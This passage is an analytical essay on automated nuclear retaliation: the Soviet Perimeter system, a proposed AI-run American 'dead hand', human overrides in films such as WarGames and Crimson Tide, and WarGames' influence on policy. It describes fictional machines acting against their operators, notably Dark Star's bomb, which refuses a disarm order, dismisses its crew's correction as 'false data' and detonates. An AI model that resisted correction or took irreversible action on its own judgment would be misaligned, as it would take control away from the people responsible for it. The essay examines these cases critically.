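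In the film, people also never delegate the launch decision to the Entity. A rule that only a president may order a launch would not have stopped it, because it follows no rules and does not seek authority. Colossus and Skynet pose a similar threat to the world, but people first gave them control of the missiles, and refusing to do so would have prevented that threat. *Peace Walker* combines a machine built for automatic retaliation with officers at NORAD who misread a screen.

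### The Soviet system behind the legend

The real system closest to these stories is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate after a strike had killed its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of it, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put new American missiles in Europe. If a strike on Moscow could prevent anyone from ordering retaliation, even a huge arsenal might fail to deter an attack. In the earlier algebra, *c* could fall close to zero.

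On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together what had happened from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. In a real war, by his account, it would have worked like this:

1. The General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
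2. The station's instruments watch for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in contact with the General Staff.
3. If they register both, the station puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites take off automatically. They carry radio transmitters, and during a 30-minute flight they broadcast the order to missile fields across the country.
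5. The missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

In the 1984 exercise, a rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The third step is disputed, including whether a person had to approve it.

Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Hoffman described a larger role for the team, in which the leader could pass the decision itself to three or four duty officers, who would work through a checklist of three conditions.

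Soviet witnesses contradict each other more sharply. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. He described a working system called the Dead Hand, which light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked about accidents such as earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and that people would activate it only in a crisis.

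Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger and that senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and it "was never realized". Surikov added that Akhromeyev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had described the trigger to the Americans as finished. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, recalled that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because the systems were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya note, however, that several other interviewees believed the trigger had been deployed for use in crises.

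These are memories, and in the cases of Korobushin and Surikov the record is a summary written from notes, so documents are more useful. Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a threatening period after notifying the enemy. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the command system never operated in that mode. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though Podvig cautions that outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post had.

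The Soviets most likely built the rockets and the bunker, and designed an automatic trigger but did not adopt it. This would explain why Korobushin and Surikov could both describe the same sensors. If so, calling Perimeter a real Doomsday Machine goes too far. A RAND policy paper, for example, lists a false indication of attack by the "Dead Hand" as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, and describes the system as able to launch without oversight from national leaders. The paper is right about the national leaders, who would be dead or out of contact, but the evidence suggests that officers could still refuse to launch.

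Korobushin's assurance that the system would be off except in a crisis doesn't rule out long periods of use. At the same interview, Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said his colleagues considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. If that counted as a crisis, the system could have been on for years, at the time when officers were readiest to believe a false alarm.

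The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, as the Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* did with the Doomsday Machine. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, later called this "utter stupidity", according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), because a retaliatory system deters only an adversary who knows about it. He was right about deterrence, but the system could also have had a use that the film leaves out. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies doesn't have to launch on a radar warning and can wait to see whether anything explodes. Podvig describes Soviet procedures designed to allow this wait. A preliminary command connected the system without launching anything, and the leaders would then normally hold back until they had confirmation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Used this way, even a secret system can reduce the danger from false alarms, provided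 the conditions that trigger it are hard to meet by accident.

The United States had the same fear of decapitation but relied mostly on people rather than machines. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people able to order a launch. The risk of advance authority is that a commander may order an attack on his own, as General Quinten does in *Red Alert*.

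Perimeter seems to have stayed in service after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the commander of Russia's missile forces, who confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Reports that artificial intelligence now runs it are unconfirmed.

### An American dead hand?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a system of its own. They expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*, *WarGames* and Skynet and mentioned all three themselves. They based their argument on warning time. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, compared with about half an hour for a land-based ballistic missile. On Blair's schedule for a Russian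 attack, the warning teams alone need four minutes.

"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" describes three options that don't involve a machine. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike and respond, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or place weapons close to its adversaries so that they felt the same pressure and agreed to arms control. The article argues that all three have serious drawbacks. Its fourth option is a system based on artificial intelligence that "detects, decides, and directs". The president would choose responses in advance, and the software would identify an attack, select the matching response and order it.

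Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious than their title. They acknowledged that artificial intelligence has failed many times, and that a computer cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learns the board game Go. They also wrote that their main concern was to make people face the shrinking time for decisions, not whether America built such a system. In *Strangelove redux* (2019), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matt Field summarized them as wanting to give artificial intelligence control over the launch button. That summary is fair to their fourth option but leaves out the other three.

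Their system would have differed from Perimeter in a way that made it more dangerous, and they presented the difference as an advantage. Perimeter's conditions include nuclear explosions, while the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack:

| | Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | Perimeter | Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, or tampering | Explosions and loss of contact with the leadership, after the leaders have activated it | Software's assessment that an attack is on its way |
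| Last human decision | Switching it on | Probably the duty officers' decision to send the order | The president's choice of responses in advance |
| Did the enemy know? | No | Not until the early 1990s | It would have to, or the system couldn't deter |

A seismic sensor can register an earthquake as a bomb, but several explosions and the silence of a whole government are hard to fake at once. Warning data is much easier to get wrong. A well-designed program might have caught NORAD's error of November 1979 as the officers did, by checking the satellites and radars, but only if its designers had anticipated that failure, which investigators could not reproduce even afterwards.

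A month later, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, attacked both halves of the argument in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He denied that the threat had changed much. Russia's new hypersonic glider is hard to track, but on a long flight it is slower than an ordinary missile and so gives the president more time. A nuclear torpedo can't reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are dangerous, but they have been for decades. O'Brien is persuasive about these weapons, but he doesn't quite answer the six-minute figure, which Lowther and McGiffin took from a RAND engineer and which concerned hypersonic cruise missiles, not gliders.

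His second objection holds even if the time really is that short. Go players can see every stone on the board, but in a crisis an adversary has good reason to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it may also destroy the satellites and communications that the program relies on. O'Brien doubted that software would handle false or missing data better than people, and thought it might do much worse. If its designers made it cautious enough to ignore strange readings, it would no longer solve the problem of speed. He accepted that artificial intelligence was useful for sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts didn't connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. A program that made the connection in time would have helped the president without deciding anything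 for him.

O'Brien suggested cheaper, less dramatic alternatives: more mobile command posts, spare communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air and stay up longer. He also suggested giving submarine captains a letter of last resort, a sealed instruction from the leader to be opened if the government has been destroyed. The letter would record a decision made in advance, like the president's list of responses in Lowther and McGiffin's scheme. But before opening it, the captain would have to satisfy himself that the government was gone, and he would not have to do so within six minutes.

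## Can a person still stop the launch?

A submarine captain with a letter of last resort can take days to find out whether his government still exists. Most people who try to stop a nuclear war in fiction have minutes, and they often fail for reasons unrelated to courage. For an override to work, a person needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the suspect machine, authority to act, and willingness to doubt. General Beringer in *WarGames* has all four:

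| Condition | What it requires | How Beringer meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person can find the error and act before the launch | He gives up launch on warning and waits for the first missiles to land |
| Independent information | Some evidence bypasses the machine in doubt | An airman answers the telephone at a base that the screens show as hit |
| Authority | The person's refusal takes effect | He commands NORAD, and his officers obey him |
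| Willingness to doubt | The person accepts that the machine may be wrong | Falken persuades him that the attack makes no sense |

An override needs all four conditions at once, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the override would work about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Making one condition certain would raise that only to 73 per cent. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, since a short deadline leaves less time to look for evidence, and a person without evidence has less reason to doubt the warning.

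### Seven seconds late

Konstantin Lopushansky's Soviet film *Letters from a Dead Man* (1986) takes place in a ruined city after a nuclear war. Professor Larsen, a Nobel laureate in physics, composes letters to his missing son, and in one he explains how the war began. A computer error triggered the command for a first strike. A technician noticed it and could have cancelled the launch, but the cup of coffee he was carrying slowed him down on his way to the machine. He arrived seven seconds late and afterward hanged himself.

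Larsen tells this as fact, but he is speculating, and nothing else in the film supports it. In his version, the technician knows that the computer is wrong and has the means to stop it, and he wants to, but he doesn't have enough time. Larsen also wonders whether the number seven means something.

Larsen's computer launches unless somebody stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop", so any delay by the technician makes war more likely. If the computer had needed his consent, the coffee would have delayed the launch and given him more time to notice the error. The false missiles that appeared on a real Strategic Air Command display for six seconds in May 1980 did no harm, because nothing could happen until an officer acted.

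Governments that fear a surprise attack have a reason to prefer Larsen's arrangement, since consent to launch may come too late or not at all. But they then depend on somebody being close enough to the machine to stop a mistaken launch.

### Arguing with a bomb

In *Dark Star* (1974), a science fiction comedy that Carpenter and O'Bannon began as film students, a starship crew destroys unstable planets with intelligent, talking bombs that it can reason with. Malfunctions twice send Bomb 20 out of its bay, and the ship's computer talks it back in.

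The last order is genuine. The crew arm the bomb to destroy a planet, but an accident with a laser stops it from dropping, so it is set to explode while still attached to the ship. Lieutenant Doolittle, the acting commander, orders it to disarm. The bomb understands him but replies that it will detonate at the programmed time. The crew could stop it with the key to the fail-safe lock, but Sergeant Pinback can't remember where he put the key.

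Doolittle's dead commander, whose frozen body can still hold a conversation, advises him to teach the bomb philosophy. Doolittle floats outside in a spacesuit and gets the bomb to agree that it knows the world only through electrical impulses, which might be misleading. It therefore has no proof that Pinback ever ordered it to explode. With seconds left, the bomb decides to think about this and returns to its bay.

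The bomb points out a flaw in Doolittle's argument almost at once, which is that it has no proof he is talking to it either. Evidence helps distinguish a true message from a false one only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. The telephone call in *WarGames* meets this condition because a destroyed base can't answer. Doolittle's argument applies to every message, so it weakens the order and the cancellation equally. When Pinback tries to give the bomb new instructions, the bomb tells him, "You are false data." It concludes that nothing exists except itself, and explodes.

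The bomber pilots in *Fail-Safe* make a similar mistake when they dismiss the president's voice as an enemy trick. People who are suspicious of every message can reject a true correction as easily as a false order.

Doolittle could have made better arguments. He gets the bomb to admit that it can explode only once, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence for exploding than for waiting. The bomb could also have checked its position. In the screenplay, automatic dampers would confine the blast to a mile across, so exploding in the bay would kill the crew and leave the planet intact. A person who checked only whether the order was authentic would miss that it no longer served its purpose.

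### Half a message

In an earlier version of Tony Scott's *Crimson Tide* (1995), the crew of an American submarine reportedly had to stop the boat's computer from launching its missiles. According to Film Stories' *Crimson Tide*, the Navy took the film-makers aboard a real submarine, hoping to put them off a story in which American technology could destroy the world. They dropped that story and wrote one about an officer who defies his captain, and no machine misreads an attack in the finished film.

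In the finished film, Russian rebels have seized a nuclear missile base. The submarine USS *Alabama* receives a valid order to strike the base before the rebels can launch. A second message begins to arrive, but a rebel submarine attacks and damages the radio, so the crew receive only a fragment. Captain Ramsey intends to carry out the last complete order. His second-in-command, Lieutenant Commander Hunter, thinks the fragment may be a cancellation and refuses to consent. Ramsey tries to replace him, and Hunter has Ramsey arrested for breaking the launch rules. Ramsey's supporters free him and retake the control room. After an armed standoff, the two men agree to wait until the last moment when a strike would still be useful. The crew repair the radio in time, and the second message turns out to be a cancellation.

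Both officers have the same information. Ramsey's position is more reasonable than the ending makes it look, because if a fragment of a message could suspend an order, an enemy could disarm a submarine by damaging its radio at the right moment. But Hunter is right that a launch can't be undone. While there is still time to strike, the main risk of waiting for the repair is that the other submarine will sink them first, so they could have agreed much earlier to wait. They would really disagree only if the deadline passed without a message, which never happens in the film.

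An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online magazine, treats Ramsey as a bad leader who dismissed information that weakened his case for launching. That judgment relies heavily on the story's outcome. If the second message had confirmed the order, Hunter would look like the one who ignored the evidence.

In The Seattle Times' *`Crimson Tide' Vs. Reality* (1995), real submariners objected to the quarrel in the film. They said that a split crew goes against their training, which requires unanimity for a decision as momentous as a launch. They explained that the second-in-command must give spoken approval that others can recognise, and that the captain and two crewmen in separate parts of the boat then turn three keys.

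If four people must agree to a launch, each has a veto, but if their training teaches them to reach agreement, a doubter may give up that veto under pressure. Suppose each of the four had a 22 per cent chance of refusing, the rate that *WarGames* invented for missile crews. At least one would refuse about 63 per cent of the time if they decided independently (1 − 0.78⁴), but only 22 per cent of the time if everyone followed the captain. In a squadron of silo missiles, the same rate of refusal would stop only about 1 per cent of launches.

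One person who doubts the order has more power to stop a launch on a submarine than in a missile silo, but the need is smaller on a submarine because it can usually stay hidden and wait. Silo crews are under the most time pressure, and they can't block a launch unless almost all of them refuse.

### Full authority and no name for the enemy

In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), written by Noah Oppenheim, a radar detects a single missile over the Pacific, on course for Chicago. Nobody knows who launched it. A nuclear specialist's essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, describes how the characters first dismiss the warning as a glitch and then become alarmed. The infrared satellites missed the launch, which could mean that someone has attacked the warning system. Two American interceptors fail to stop the missile. Bateman and Oppenheim (2025) say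 in a podcast about the film that the crisis lasts 19 minutes.

General Brady, the head of Strategic Command, recommends immediate retaliation. China, Russia and Iran have mobilised their forces, and he worries about what will follow. Jake Baerington, the deputy national security adviser, wants the president to wait until they know who fired. The president thinks waiting would amount to surrender but can't bring himself to order a strike. The film ends while he is still looking through the plans, without revealing who attacked or what he decides. Dan Karbler, who advised Bigelow on set, told 404 Media that this was deliberate.

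Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* raises the possibility that artificial intelligence had some part in the attack, but no AI decides anything in the film. People read the screens, argue about them and advise the president, who has complete authority and can prevent an American launch simply by not ordering one. The Popverse article "What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite get wrong" is therefore mistaken to group the film with *The Terminator* and *WarGames* as a contest between humans and machines.

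The president does not know who fired, and he seems to lack time. Michael Klare, a scholar of international security, describes the choice in *A House of Dynamite* (2025), an essay named after the film. The president can wait to identify the attacker, or launch at once against Chinese, Russian and North Korean bases in the hope of preventing further attacks. Launching would inevitably bring retaliation from whatever forces survived.

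But the president has little reason to decide before the warhead reaches Chicago. Retaliation can't save the city, and one warhead falling there would leave American silos and submarines untouched. In Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)*, Jeffrey Lewis says of the film's push for an immediate counterstrike against an unknown attacker, "It made no sense to me." He says that advisers would probably tell a real president to ride out the attack. If the warhead exploded, laboratories could trace its nuclear material to a particular country, and the president could decide then.

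The size of the attack is also a clue. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told the same reporters that nobody sane would fire one missile at a major American city without warning. This is close to Petrov's reasoning about five missiles. Several of the experts suggested that the launch might be a false alarm or might have been faked by a cyberattack. Baerington could have argued this point much more forcefully.

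Still, the film is about people who may not give the good advice Lewis describes. Officials who have rehearsed deciding under a deadline might keep to that deadline even when the attack they face doesn't require it. That seems to me the film's most believable idea, whether or not the Pentagon's complaint about the interceptors is justified.

### What a change of mind can measure

Willingness to doubt is the easiest condition for researchers to test. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

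The participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised on five images with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

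People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Since half of the advice was wrong, it must have contradicted about half of all first answers. Advice that agreed with people gave them no reason to change. If they changed only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 per cent of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

Several things affected how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI:

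| Influence | How often people changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and experience of AI | 20% at the lowest level, 25% at a middling level, 16% at the highest |
| Success in practice | Over 25% for people with no correct answers, 18% for those with a perfect score |
| Difficulty | About 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds |
| Description of the AI as well tested | About 1.7 percentage points higher |

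The results on knowledge support Horowitz and Kahn's main theory, that people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot. But the differences are small, and their basic statistical model accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who changed an answer. When the instructions described both the AI and the human analyst as well trained, people deferred more often to the analyst, so a story in which officers believe a confident colleague would be just as realistic as one in which they believe a computer.

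People moved towards good advice as well as bad, so a changed answer wasn't always an error. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice images right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to a well-tested system. The bias that matters for false alarms is deferring despite solid evidence, as an officer would if he trusted a screen full of missiles while every radar was clear. The participants had no second sensor, so the experiment tests how readily people doubt themselves more than how they weigh a machine against independent information.

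Horowitz and Kahn defend studying the general public by arguing that fairly junior staff identify aircraft and have no special advantage at this task. That is plausible for identifying aircraft in images but applies less easily to a warning centre, where officers have trained for years and know the consequences of a mistake. Other research they review found that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, and after seeing one fail, even if it is normally reliable. In 1980, Harold Brown worried that repeated false alarms could reduce trust in the same way.

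High stakes don't always make people doubt a computer, however. In 2003, errors in the American Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. A more sceptical individual would have had to break with the organisation's practice in seconds.

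### Do stories overrate the lone doubter?

A writer who invents a false alarm knows from the start that the person who doubts it will be right. The real people remembered for their doubts were also right. Petrov is famous for this, as is Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer whom many accounts credit with opposing the use of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so nobody could have wrongly dismissed one.

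A perfect record of rejecting false alarms can't show that someone would recognise a real attack. None of the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking at the data would have been right each time.

The person may also be the one who is wrong. General Quinten in *Red Alert* is also a lone dissenter, and he starts a war because he is convinced that he understands the danger better than his government does. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, among people who had done badly during practice and knew least about AI, only about half of the changed answers were corrections, while the rest went from right to wrong. Among those who had done equally badly but knew most about AI, nearly 70 per cent of the changes were corrections.

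There is nevertheless a good case for giving weight to doubt, and it doesn't require the doubter to be wise. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *F* the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *W* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Waiting is better as long as

*p* < *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*)

If submarines can retaliate later, *W* is fairly small. If *F* is ten times *W*, a leader should wait unless the chance of a real attack is above 91 per cent. For a country that could lose its whole arsenal in the first strike, *W* might seem as large as *F*, and the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Its officers, even if just as sensible, would have reason to launch on a much less certain warning.

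A system can build in this preference by requiring several people to start a launch and letting any one of them stop it, as on a submarine. But the power to refuse doesn't help a crew tell true orders from false ones. If four submarines received the same mistaken order, and each independently had the 63 per cent chance of a refusal calculated above, at least one would fire about 84 per cent of the time. The chance would be the same if the order were genuine. Giving more people a veto would lower the chance of a launch in both cases. To stop only false orders, the crews would need a way to check an order that didn't depend on the message itself.

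## What did governments do in response to the stories?

After *WarGames*, American officials worked to keep intruders out of government computers, which is a different problem from preventing false warnings of attack. They rebutted most other films about nuclear war. Rules requiring humans to make the launch decision came only in the 2020s, and the officials who drafted the first one say it came from an expert commission rather than any film.

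### A president's question

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the night after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had arranged the screening. He told MEL Magazine that the Reagans used to come to his parents' Saturday dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signalled that he would call her, and offered her office a screening.

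The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed the meeting in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan asked whether anyone had seen the film and described the plot in detail while some lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), an order on the security of communications and computers.

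As quoted, Reagan doesn't say what "something like this" was. Kaplan adds his own explanation, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?", outside the quotation marks. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), an article by the lawyer Kevin Bankston, presents both sentences as Reagan's words.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, remembers a different worry. He told MEL Magazine that when it ended, Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen, and that she meant a computer malfunction nearly causing a nuclear disaster. In a 2018 Washington Times article, he wrote that the president also worried about an accidental launch.

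These memories are compatible, since the Reagans could have asked about different things on different days. But if the president also meant an accidental launch, his officials answered a narrower question than he had asked. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that those countries could someday do the same to American ones. A NORAD officer could also have answered yes, citing the test scenario that had appeared on the warning screens in November 1979.

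Vessey's reply was only partly independent confirmation of the film. Willis Ware, the RAND computer scientist who assured the film's writers that an outsider could get into NORAD, had written a paper on the dangers of shared networks in April 1967. According to Kaplan, he was also an old friend of Latham's and had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board. Ware's warnings therefore reached Reagan by two separate routes, through Hollywood and through the Pentagon. But Latham also had his own evidence, from what the NSA was already doing to other countries.

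### What the directive covers

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (NSDD-145, 1984) warns that electronic systems are "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation", that foreign nations already use such techniques extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could use them too. Reagan ordered departments to secure any system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. He set up a steering group under his national security adviser and a committee to write detailed policies, and he made the director of the NSA the "national manager" of the effort.

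The released text, from which censors have removed at least one paragraph, does not mention missile warning, simulations or launch authority. If NORAD had followed it fully, David probably could not have reached WOPR, but a careless technician could still have put a practice attack on the live screens. NORAD addressed that risk with a separate test site.

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film's writers, claimed in MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took their systems further offline and "more humans were put in the loop". Nothing in the released directive supports the claim about humans, and an American president's order could not explain what the Soviets did.

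Kaplan somewhat exaggerates when he writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. Reagan told the government only to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist the owners of private systems. But the NSA's new role did extend well beyond military secrets. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) applied to ordinary federal computers. The policy also casts doubt on MEL Magazine's statement that privacy concerns kept the directive's policy committee from ever forming, because the steering group above that committee was clearly active.

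Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman and civil libertarian, objected to giving a spy agency such a role by presidential order, and Congress passed a law to override the order. GAO's testimony on the bill, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), found that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The dispute was mostly about who should protect civilian computers, and by then it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

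### Would there have been a directive anyway?

NSDD-145 replaced a policy on protecting telecommunications that Jimmy Carter had issued in 1977. The CIA's files contain an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note dated 7 September 1983 that describes the project as a revision of Carter's policy. Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite the policy. It first met on 29 August, about eleven weeks after Vessey gave Reagan his answer. The NSA supplied the first draft.

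The CIA official who wrote the note was worried that the NSA had added computers to the draft. Carter's policy covered telecommunications, and the official wrote that the addition "significantly changes" its scope. One would expect this change if Reagan's question had prompted the work, and the timing fits. The note mentions neither the film nor the question, but this is weak evidence against Kaplan's account, because an official passing a draft to his superiors has little reason to explain where the idea came from.

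Later drafts make it harder to argue that the film led directly to the directive. Notes in a later file from the CIA (1983) show that the agency's deputy director had computers removed from one draft, leaving only communications. In early February 1984 the NSA produced another draft, which a CIA official complained contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version". It covered computers again, and they stayed in. If everyone had understood that the president wanted a policy on computer break-ins because of *WarGames*, the CIA would have had trouble removing computers even for a few weeks.

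The film probably helped people who already had a proposal. Latham and the NSA had the expertise, were worried about the problem and had an interest in a larger role, and an existing policy was due for revision. The president's question gave them a reason to include computers in the policy and showed that he would be receptive. Without the film, the government would probably still have issued a new policy, though perhaps later and perhaps without covering computers. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, calls it the "WarGames effect" when experts use a film to get attention for a danger they have failed to publicise by other means.

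### From the cinema to the hacking law

Bankston credits *WarGames* with a second policy. In 1984 Congress passed its first law against breaking into computers, and two years later it expanded this into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law on hacking. He points out that committees showed clips from the film at their hearings and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat.

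Congress was considering a computer crime bill by Bill Nelson of Florida more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. The House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights' *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) is the record of a hearing on the bill in September 1982.

In 1983 lawmakers also had a real case to consider. The 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin, had reportedly broken into dozens of systems, including computers at a New York cancer hospital and at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, 1984) describes three days of hearings in autumn 1983. The subcommittee watched a short clip of *WarGames*, and its first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s.

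Patrick said that good security needed common sense more than money. The hackers had entered the Los Alamos system with a password that was printed in the manufacturer's manual and that nobody had changed. They created an account so that they could return, and named it "Joshua" after the password in *WarGames*. Patrick told a congressman that he had first questioned the ethics of this once the FBI knocked at his door.

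The film's influence is therefore hard to separate from that of the real case, since the film helped people understand the 414s, who in turn made it seem realistic. But the subcommittee did not fully share the film's view of the danger. It concluded that the greatest threat came from people with permission to use a system, despite the attention hackers were getting, and recommended a national commission, better training and stricter checks on staff. Ware, who also testified, suggested that a computer should disconnect anyone who had failed to log in after three or five attempts, a rule that would have ended WOPR's search for the launch codes within seconds.

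Pressure also came from Congress. *Attacks on computers*, a summary prepared at Los Alamos, counts six computer crime bills introduced in the House in 1983. By April 1984 the administration was trying to keep up. White House lawyer John Roberts (1984), the future chief justice, reported in *Computer Crime Legislation* that Congressman Hughes would start work on his own bill on 26 April unless the Justice Department's version arrived first.

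I think *WarGames* influenced this law less than it influenced NSDD-145. Reagan asked his question because he had seen the film, and no one has suggested another reason. Congress had a bill, a witness and a group of real intruders, and would very likely have passed a law without the film, though the clip probably made the case easier to explain.

### Did the film change nuclear policy?

Weinberg gave two slightly different accounts of whether films influenced Reagan. In The Washington Times, he called *WarGames* the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking in office, but added that it "reinforced" views Reagan already held. He told MEL Magazine it was "just not true" that films had influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons.

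The dates support the more cautious version. Weinberg connects Reagan's fear of an accidental launch with his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. But Reagan announced that plan in March 1983, nearly three months before he saw *WarGames*. New America gives more credit to the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, whose advisory council sent Reagan reports that he drew on for the speech. They influenced him by proposing a policy as advisers, so their role is poor evidence that stories influence policy. Weinberg also suggests that the film was "perhaps" in the back of Reagan's mind when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1986, but he offers no evidence.

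The case for *The Day After* is slightly better, though it isn't a story about a machine's mistake. In November 1983, about 100 million people watched this television film about the effects of a nuclear attack on Kansas. Common Dreams' *Picturing Armageddon*, an opinion article on official reactions to nuclear films, quotes Reagan's diary: "It's very effective & left me greatly depressed." Some people argue that the film softened his language about the Soviet Union and helped lead to the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The diary is good evidence of what Reagan felt. But the treaty came four years after the film, when the Soviet Union had a new leader, and Weinberg says Reagan's opinions were settled long before.

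### Officials as film critics

The US government initially resisted *The Day After*. According to Common Dreams, the White House discouraged the production, and the Pentagon wanted the script to make clear that the Soviets had fired first. When the producers didn't agree, the Pentagon refused to give them footage of real nuclear explosions.

Governments resisted these stories more often than they responded with curiosity, as Reagan did to *WarGames*. Two weeks before *On the Beach* opened in 1959, the United States Information Agency, which promoted American policy abroad, sent out a guide to answering the film. In it, fallout from a war in the northern hemisphere slowly kills everyone in Australia. The agency called the film "highly fictionalized" and argued that fallout weakens quickly and would affect only the countries attacked and their neighbours. It said that in the southern hemisphere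 "an ordinary basement would suffice". The agency had a fair scientific objection to the idea that everyone would die, but it didn't answer the film's more basic point about what would happen to the countries that fought.

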